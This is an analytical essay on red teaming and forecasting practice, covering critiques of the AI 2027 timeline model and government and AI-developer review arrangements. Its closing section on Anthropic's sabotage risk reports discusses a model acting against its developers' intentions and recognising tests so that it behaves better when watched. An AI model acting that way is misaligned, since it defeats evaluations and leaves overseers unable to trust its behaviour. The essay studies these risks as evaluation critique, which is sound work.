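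According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast as of April 2025 was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2028. Eli Lifland, the main author of the timeline forecast, had a median of 2031. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

Readers could easily miss the difference between the most likely year and the median. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quoted Kokotajlo as predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The team added a note about medians to the scenario's front page only in November 2025. When newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change.

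### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist using the name titotal published the most detailed attack on the forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). Nobody had assigned titotal to disagree, so the dissent was sincere, the kind that worked better than devil's advocacy in Nemeth's experiments.

The simpler of the team's two models uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In early 2025 the figure was about 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Each then gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On one, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On the other, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the time needed for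 $n$ doublings is

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large $n$ gets. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, whatever time horizon it starts from. The next table applies both curves to working time, before allowing for AI speeding up research.

| Starting horizon | Target | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
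|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

On the second curve, an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would become a superhuman coder in under four years. A forecast that barely depends on how good AI is today needs strong support, and titotal found little. The team had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but this implied slower growth, and the team withdrew the argument.

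In December 2025, the team replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that how easily the horizon doubles depends on what AI can do rather than on the date, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. By that rule, the nanosecond AI would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the absurd result would no longer follow.

The team also defended the curve's shape. They argued that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach, because it could finish anything a person could, however long the person took. They also argued that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

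These are decent reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but they don't show when or how sharply. If each doubling took 15 percent less time than the last, instead of 10, the curve would reach infinity after 30 months, and at 5 percent it would take 90. The original model used 10 percent with no uncertainty, and a caption in the scenario gave the figure as 15. Lifland had already added uncertainty to this number in an update released shortly before the critique. When he later wrote down his own intuitions about coding projects, he found that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

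### The bug and the unused curve

Both models assumed that AI would speed up AI research on the way to the superhuman coder. On Lifland's estimates, AI already made research 1.1 times as fast, and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the end. If $x$ is the share of the distance covered, the code calculated the multiplier as

$$V = 1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^x$$

Running a version of this backwards, titotal got a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI had made research slower than having no AI at all. This was a bug. Lifland had meant only the part above 1 to grow:

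$$V = 1 + 0.1 \times 75^x$$

Halfway to the superhuman coder, the first formula gives 3.06 and the second gives 1.87. Fixing the mistake made the model's median nine months later. Over a hundred people had commented on the scenario before publication, but nobody found the mistake until someone checked what the model implied about the past.

The team preferred its second model, which first estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which put the date between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal called the write-up false, then apologised after finding the ranges in one of its tables. The team said the curve had informed its judgement and agreed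 to explain this better.

Adjusting a fitted curve by judgement is reasonable, especially with so few data, but readers who see a curve drawn through data points will naturally assume that the forecast comes from it. A graph of time horizons that the team shared widely had the same problem. Lifland confirmed that it gave only a "rough sense" of the model, and it looked quite different from the model's actual runs.

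The hardest objection to answer was that almost any curve could fit the data. METR had 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which points to trust.

| Assumption | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, with Jurkovic's estimates | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
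| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

The team liked this section and said it would have fitted well on its own blog, but still thought a flawed model was better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI might do a lawyer's job, even if they never write down a number. But this is at least as good a reason to publish a wide range of dates as to publish a story about one of them.

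### How the dates moved

The team corrected the simpler model after criticism from titotal and Peter Johnson, and made some small fixes of its own. These changes moved the model's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30. The team paid each critic $500. Lifland's own median had been 2030 from the start, because he had allowed for unnoticed errors in the model.

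The next table shows how the two men's median dates for AGI changed. The April 2026 figures come from applying the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
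| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland attributes his move to 2033 partly to the corrected model, so the critics helped change his forecast. He and Kokotajlo then moved back toward earlier dates because AI coding improved faster than they had expected. The new model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one.

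The team also scored its early predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the scenario predicted that the best score on a standard coding test would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, and it rose only to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the misleading graph.

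An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favourable, putting reality only about a month behind the scenario in September 2025. It checked whether the events predicted for mid-2025 had happened. Most of those predictions were general descriptions, such as AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice, which are easier to get right than a test score.

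In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's. They also recorded a clear miss, because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had brought its AI projects together by mid-2026 and given priority to computing power, as it does in the scenario.

These grades are useful, but they depend on which measures the team chose and how it averaged them. The scenario can't be given a Brier score because it doesn't attach probabilities to its events. Some measures also matter more than others. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and in August progress on that measure was well behind progress on the others.

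### The November 2026 forecast

Three months later the team thought the same measure was five months *ahead* of the scenario, mainly because of a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined test score 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed.

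In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

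That is a large change to base on such an uncertain estimate. With other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9. At 1.1, with the same 80 percent share, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8 percent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but removed the evidence from the public version of its report, so outsiders can't check it.

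Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. He also points out that METR studied only AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence later agree that AI could automate that research, but think it would then need data from other fields, which take time to collect. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about the need for those data.

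Another critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), used figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At 80 percent reliability, the time horizon in *AI 2027* was 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. A factor of 111 is nearly seven doublings, which would take about two and a half years at a steady 4.5 months each. The scenario's curve was about METR's tidy test tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that the curve was wrong about those tasks, but it does suggest that a given horizon on them means much less in ordinary work.

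If a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, the original model's 55 percent will get a better Brier score than the corrected 30 percent (0.20 against 0.49). If not, the corrected figure will score better (0.09 against 0.30). Fixing a real bug improves a model's reasoning, but it can make the forecast worse if another error was pushing the date the other way. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so if companies or governments do, a late arrival won't show that the forecast was wrong.

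### What tabletop exercises can predict

The exercises were the team's main way of exploring what governments would do once a superhuman coder existed, which the timeline model doesn't cover. Most exercises end with superintelligence. AI Futures Project reports that cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few exercises escalate to a world war.

Every game begins with a superhuman coder and a successful theft, so these results aren't probabilities. The number of games is also small. If 3 out of 30 games ended in world war, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 2 to 27 percent, even if the players behaved exactly as real leaders would.

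Role-play can predict some decisions well, though. Kesten Green tested it in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), using six real disputes whose outcomes were known. Some people read a description of a dispute and predicted the outcome, game theorists did the same using their expertise, and others acted out the dispute as the parties.

| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
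| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Role-play probably did better because each side reacts to the other, which is hard to work out alone. Six disputes is a small sample, however many people took part. Each role-play forecast also needed about six people. The disputes were much simpler than a contest over AI, because the parties and their aims were known and forecasters chose from a short list of possible outcomes.

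Green's result therefore gives some reason to trust an exercise about how Washington would respond next month to a theft of AI software, but not one about when AI will gain a particular ability. Players can't discover that by negotiating, so the organisers have to decide it for them. The US National Academies have likewise cautioned that wargaming is not a forecasting tool.

The longest published record of AI strategy games comes from *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act for governments and companies competing to develop advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between the players tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change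 the course of a game.

These patterns come from organisers' experience of running the games, not from a controlled comparison, and the rules may have produced some of them. A game that rewards whoever develops AI first, for example, will produce races. The patterns are still useful as a list of problems that a real agreement would have to survive. Organisers could learn more by asking players to forecast specific government decisions due within a year, then comparing their answers with forecasts from people who had not played.

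### Did the story help or mislead?

Within weeks of publication, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website. Scoblic and Tetlock's worry about scenarios applies here, because a vivid story, like a detailed list of possibilities, seems more likely than it is. Even if each of ten developments is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 11 percent chance of coming true. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the team had tried to choose the most likely main course of events but that many details were individually unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story.

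The technical supplements may have made this worse. titotal objected most strongly to people treating "shoddy toy models as rigorous research" and making life decisions based on them. In the comments on the critique, a reader suggested that the team had tuned the model to fit its own intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to, but probably had done so to some extent. He was also reluctant to add a prominent warning about this, because some readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless. Leaving out a caveat for that reason puts persuasion ahead of accuracy, and Lifland admitted that his reluctance could be motivated reasoning.

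AI 2027 is defended on the grounds that claims about the future are usually too vague to be wrong. It made its claims "as concrete and quantitative as possible" so that people could argue with them, and this clearly worked. Critics found a bug because the code was public, and anyone can see that the predicted coding score was too high and that the Chinese government didn't do what the scenario said. The red team in Gerber's account said only that Afghan forces *might* not be capable, which can't be checked in the same way.

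The details that exposed errors were mostly in the code and the numerical predictions, which the team could have published without a story. But the story attracted critics such as titotal, who had been content to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, and examined the code only because the story kept spreading.

The corrections appeared mostly in long technical posts and probably reached far fewer people than the story did, and the title still includes 2027. Nobody seems to have asked readers for their probabilities before and after reading *AI 2027*, so we don't know how much it changed their views, or whether they ended up closer to the authors' medians or to the year in the title.

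## How governments and AI developers have adopted the two practices

Critics of *AI 2027* could run its code, and its authors chose to answer them. People who challenge a government's or a company's judgement often have neither advantage. When assessing a standing arrangement for red teaming or forecasting, it helps to ask who picks the challengers, whether they see the evidence, whether the decision-maker has to answer them, and whether anyone scores the forecasts. Governments and AI developers have set up many such arrangements since 2001, but most neglect the scoring of forecasts.

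### American law and analytic standards

Congress made red teaming a legal duty after the intelligence failures over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Iraq's supposed weapons. Section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis of their conclusions. Section 1019 provides for regular reviews of finished reports, which check, among other things, whether analysts have separated evidence from assumptions and stated their uncertainty properly. Section 1020 lets analysts take complaints about bias or political pressure to a designated person.

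The law requires agencies to carry out alternative analysis only "as appropriate", so they choose which judgements to challenge and which of their staff will do it. Those staff can see secret evidence that most outside critics can't. But the president and other readers don't have to explain why they rejected an alternative. A decade after the law passed, most of the finished documents that RAND reviewed showed no use of a structured technique, though an agency could comply without using a named technique.

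The standards that followed, in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (issued in 2007 and revised in 2015), deal more directly with forecasts. Analysts must explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and say when a judgement has changed. The directive also defines words of likelihood as percentage ranges, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "unlikely" 20 to 45 percent, and "almost no chance" 1 to 5 percent.

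With a fixed scale, readers can roughly score a report that contains no numbers. If an event that analysts called "unlikely" happens, their Brier score could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.64, depending on which probability in the range they had in mind. The scale also has nothing below 1 percent, where many forecasts of catastrophes from AI and engineered diseases lie. Reviewers who grade a report soon after it appears can judge only its reasoning, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

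The CIA's Red Cell predates the law. George Tenet, then the agency's director, created it just after the September 2001 attacks to write short, speculative papers on possibilities that other analysts were neglecting. Despite the name, its members mostly offer alternative analysis instead of playing the adversary. A 2010 paper, which WikiLeaks published, considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

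A "what if" paper can be useful even if the event it describes never happens, because it may lead officials to think about something they had ignored. Such papers are almost impossible to score. A team that writes hundreds of them will eventually describe something that happens, and people will remember that paper better than the rest.

### Why the prediction markets closed

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing a Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on political and economic events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Trading had not begun, so the cancellation is not evidence of how accurate the market would have been.

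The Intelligence Community Prediction Market ran from 2010 to 2020. Officials with access to a classified network could use secret evidence to trade on questions about world events, and the market scored them automatically. They could challenge the consensus without an invitation. The market's forecasts seemed more accurate than analysts' written reports.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz later interviewed national security professionals about why the agencies had not built such forecasts into their reporting. The main obstacles were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do, rather than poor accuracy.

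The lack of interest is partly understandable. A market price comes with no explanation, so an official who finds it surprising has little to examine or dispute. Nobody had to respond to the price, and an agency could publish a report that contradicted the market without mentioning it. Requiring analysts to explain any large gap between their own estimate and the market's would have taken little effort and might have given officials a reason to read both.

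Georgetown's public crowd-forecasting project survived by moving to the University of Maryland, where it became INFER, and later to RAND. In 2026 RAND was still urging analysts to add forecasting to their usual techniques, more than a decade after the IARPA tournaments showed how to score and improve it.

### Army futures and Army science

The US Army has several programmes for imagining war in 2040. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined whether these programmes helped the Army avoid being surprised by new technology. Its report, *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), found "no substantive evidence of integration" between this work and the Army's own scientific research.

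Two of the programmes were supposed to bring soldiers and scientists together. In Focused Excursions, run by the Army Research Laboratory, they hold wargames every quarter. The Futures Studies Program develops the Army's official idea of how it will fight. The scientists' work in Focused Excursions was meant to inform the Futures Studies Program, whose participants would send comments back. In practice, senior commanders and the futures staff provided most of the scenarios, and scientists had little chance to tell them what new technology might make possible.

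Secrecy made this worse, because the Futures Studies Program usually met at the "secret" level and the scientists' programme at a lower one, and scientists could not easily get the reports from either. Both admitted only Army personnel. The committee also could not tell how often scientists attended the futures meetings or whether anyone measured the results.

A third programme, the Mad Scientist Initiative, avoids most of these faults. The Army set it up in response to the 9/11 Commission's criticism that officials had lacked imagination. It publishes all its work, involves universities, companies and national laboratories, and has the most independent participants of the three programmes. But it has the least access to decisions, because it has few staff and no route for getting its ideas into research programmes, and its organisers have found it hard to get their scenarios into wargames.

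The committee recommends closer links between the programmes, a stronger role for senior scientists and a shared system for tracking ideas. A planned merger of the two commands that house the programmes could make this easier. These are sensible remedies for lost reports, but none of the committee's four recommendations on futures work includes scoring forecasts. If the Army adopts all four, more scientists will read its scenarios, but it still won't know which programme's forecasts of technology are most accurate.

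The committee is also too confident about the methods themselves. It writes that scenario planning "has been proven to reduce multiple types of biases", including overconfidence, but Tetlock's experiments with scenarios suggest more caution.

Its list of science fiction that anticipated real weapons has a similar weakness. The committee admits that it chose the examples with hindsight and that far more fictional technologies have never appeared. Its first example is Jules Verne's 1870 novel, which it credits with foreseeing submarines that could destroy ships, but a Confederate submarine had already sunk a Union warship in 1864. The list also includes an armoured suit with functions like those in the film *Iron Man*, which the Army began work on in 2012 and cancelled in 2019 because it wasn't technically feasible. To find out whether fiction helps, someone would have to record in advance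 which ideas looked promising and then count how many worked.

### British planning for emergencies

In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that each of the four UK governments use red teams to examine the evidence, policies and advice behind its plans for emergencies that affect the whole country. According to the inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, these teams "should be brought in from outside of government and the Civil Service".

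The UK Government replied in January 2025 that red teams were "an effective means" of challenge. It promised to strengthen its central red-teaming capability and to tell departments when they were expected to use it. It also cited existing red teams and a crisis course that taught civil servants about red teaming. But the reply did not mention bringing in red teams from outside, as Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* pointed out. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response did accept the principle of scrutiny from outside the Civil Service.

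The UK government has instead developed several ways to challenge its judgements, some of which involve outsiders. The table draws on two Cabinet Office documents, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) and *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

| Arrangement | Challengers | What they examine | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team for the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment | A new function within government, with support from the Government Office for Science | 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies | Officials say they are acting on the findings, in an internal assessment |
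| Advisory groups for the national risk assessment | Scientific and technical experts, with independent chairs | Estimates of each risk's likelihood and impact | Two-way feedback between experts and officials |
| Panels on whole-country emergencies | Experts from outside government, with an outside chair | Plans, through documents and interviews with officials | A published account of the conclusions and of actions taken, unless secrecy prevents it |

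The panels come closest to what the Inquiry wanted, although the government presented them as its response to a different recommendation, which called for an independent body created by law. They are also the only one of the three arrangements in which ministers have promised to answer the challengers publicly. The Cabinet Office still decides when to convene them, through the UK Resilience Academy, its training body for emergencies.

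The panels have started slowly. The Cabinet Office had planned for them to begin work in April 2026. The minister received a parliamentary question that month about which plans the academy had scrutinised in the past year. In the answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), the minister named none and described a pilot in December 2025, "ahead of launching the full programme". The Cabinet Office used almost the same words in its implementation report in the summer of 2026.

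The red team for the capabilities assessment is further along, but its question was narrower. The assessment measures how well prepared the government is for its "reasonable worst-case scenarios", the worst plausible version of each emergency. A red team that keeps to that question might find that the country has too few hospital beds for the flu pandemic in the plan. It would be less likely to notice that the next pandemic may not be flu, which planners overlooked before Covid-19. The Inquiry had separately asked the government to stop relying on a single scenario for each risk, and officials expect to start applying the lessons of a review of their method in 2027.

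A large pandemic exercise in autumn 2025 was also due to include a red team. The public can't yet judge the team's findings. The Inquiry wanted reports on such exercises within three months, but the Cabinet Office aimed to publish this one in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise.

In April 2026 the UK Resilience Academy promoted the UK Ministry of Defence's red-teaming handbook to civilian departments. This appears to be the third edition, which the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre had announced almost five years earlier in *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021). That edition encourages officials to challenge their own work, whereas the Inquiry, which has published the handbook as evidence, wants outsiders to do it.

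The Inquiry's argument is stronger for judgements that a whole department shares, because officials who all assume that the next pandemic will be flu are unlikely to correct one another. But using outsiders is not enough, since the people who picked Team B's outside members could predict what they would say. The Inquiry's recommendation doesn't specify who should choose the red teams, which may matter as much as where they come from.

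Scoring would also be fairly easy to add. For each danger in the national risk assessment, officials estimate the chance that it will occur within the next two to five years. If they gave each of 40 independent risks a 5 percent chance over five years, about two should occur. Six or more would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low, because that would happen only about 1.4 percent of the time if the estimates were right. Officials would first have to decide what counts as an occurrence, such as whether to count a pandemic that kills half as many people as the worst-case scenario.

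Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform that the Cabinet Office launched in April 2020, could help Britain test strategic judgements. Within about a year it attracted 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. The government's replies to the Inquiry about red teams do not mention it.

The UK government publishes measures of activity. By mid-2026 its crisis course had trained more than 4,500 civil servants. The government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025) marks a recommendation as "closed" once officials have completed the required actions. A department could train all its staff and close every recommendation without making its risk estimates more accurate.

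### Finland and the Atlantic current

Even a well-run outside red team can ask the wrong question. The Finnish Academy of Science and Letters runs "Science Sparring", in which researchers from several fields challenge early drafts of government policy. They discuss the drafts directly with the responsible officials, who can still change them. In October 2025 the subject was Finland's readiness for a collapse of the Atlantic current system that keeps northern Europe mild. Scientists disagree about whether and when it will collapse.

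The researchers mapped the likely effects on the climate, food and infrastructure, and questioned the assumptions behind the map. Linda Lammensalo, who works on the programme, reconsidered this approach during a fellowship at a British research centre. In *Policy Red Teaming* (Lammensalo, 2026), she worries that the group built elaborate causal chains on top of deep uncertainty and so created "false precision".

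For example, suppose five steps lead from the collapse of the current to a food shortage, and each has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of a shortage is then $0.5^5$, or about 3 percent. If the chance of each step could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, the chance of a shortage could be anywhere from 0.2 to 17 percent.

The 3 percent may also be the wrong middle estimate. Perhaps all five steps depend on how quickly the climate changes, so that they are all 30 percent likely, all 50 percent or all 70 percent. If those three cases are equally plausible, the chance of a shortage is

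$$\frac{0.3^5 + 0.5^5 + 0.7^5}{3} \approx 0.067$$

or nearly 7 percent, more than twice the first answer. Multiplying a best guess for each step gives the wrong total when the same unknown affects them all.

Lammensalo now thinks a better question would have been "Where does Finland's preparedness currently assume climate stability?" This avoids the long chain, and the answers would help with other climate shocks too. But the answers could include crops, harbours, heating and power lines. A ministry that can't afford to protect them all would still need to know which are most likely to fail.

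Short conditional forecasts could help here. Engineers can estimate whether the power grid would meet demand if winters became five degrees colder, without knowing whether the ocean current will collapse. Their estimate has only one or two uncertain steps, and they can test parts of it against past cold spells.

Lammensalo takes the good feedback from ministries and participants as proof that the programme is on the right track. The feedback is good evidence that people find the sessions useful, but Lammensalo's own doubts about this session show why good feedback can't establish whether the analysis was sound.

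### What the EU asks of AI developers

The European Union has made forecasting part of AI regulation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to define tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far.

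The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They have to explain their reasoning, including their assumptions and uncertainties. A company that takes this forecast seriously will have some warning of when it needs stronger protections.

The code doesn't set up a system for scoring forecasts, though regulators could add one. If eight companies each made a yearly forecast for each of the four kinds of risk the code specifies, there would be 32 forecasts a year. They would be far from independent, because the same advances in AI would affect most of them, but a few years of results could still show whether companies consistently expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do.

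A company also has unusual power over whether its own forecast comes true. It defines the tier, decides when to train the next model, and usually runs the tests that show whether the model has reached the tier. A company that gives a 10 percent chance of reaching the next tier within a year could make that forecast look good by testing less thoroughly. Having outsiders resolve the question would prevent this, and a second forecast made by outsiders would also help.

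The code requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the risks the companies have identified. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company has searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators should get enough time and access to do the work properly, and the suggested minimum is 20 working days per evaluation.

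The company picks the evaluators, so it could favour those it expects to be lenient. But in its report to the EU's AI Office, it must explain why it went ahead with the model, whether outside advice influenced the decision, and under what conditions its reasons would no longer hold. Describing those conditions is close to a premortem, and regulators could turn them into forecasting questions with deadlines.

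### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in letting outsiders criticise its reasoning as well as test its models. In October 2025 it published a pilot "sabotage risk report" on its model Claude Opus 4. The report assessed the risk that the model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, would do something that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. An internal team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work and an outside organisation, METR, each reviewed the argument, and Anthropic published both reviews.

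METR agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument for it. In March 2026 it reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was to the evidence from behavioural tests, because a model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Anthropic could therefore have missed some milder kinds of misbehaviour, and METR wanted the company to investigate this more thoroughly.

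The objection weakens the evidence a good test result provides. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a set of tests 95 percent of the time, and a badly behaved one passes 20 percent of the time. A reader who initially sees a 10 percent chance that the model is badly behaved should lower that estimate to about 2 percent after a pass. If a badly behaved model can recognise the tests and so passes 80 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 9 percent. Anthropic and METR could agree that the overall risk was very low because they also had other reasons, such as the model's limited capabilities.

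One of METR's reasons was that the model had by then been in public use for several weeks without a serious incident. This evidence is relevant, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model. A reviewer who finished before that decision would have had more influence on it, though less evidence to work with. This review came too late to affect the release, but it could improve the next decision and the public's understanding of this one.

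The reviews changed Anthropic's procedure but not the overall judgement on the two models. In February 2026 the company adopted a policy of publishing regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. A sound judgement should survive criticism, so the lack of change doesn't mean the reviews failed. METR was free to disagree publicly, so its agreement carries more weight than a similar statement from someone assigned to support the judgement. But Anthropic chose its reviewer, and METR needs the company's cooperation to see confidential evidence. Readers can't know how a reviewer with a much more pessimistic view of AI would have judged the same material.

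The larger difficulty is that nobody can score "very low but not negligible" as a forecast. Anthropic and METR could agree on the words while one meant a 1 in 100 chance and the other meant 1 in 10,000.

METR and Anthropic could come closer to testing their judgements by separately forecasting smaller events, before either sees the other's numbers. For example, each could estimate the probability that Anthropic will confirm within a year that one of its models deliberately corrupted the company's research, and forecast what METR's proposed investigation would find. If METR gave a 30 percent chance that the model behaved noticeably worse when it didn't recognise a test, and Anthropic gave 5 percent, the result would be some evidence of whose judgement to trust on the next model.
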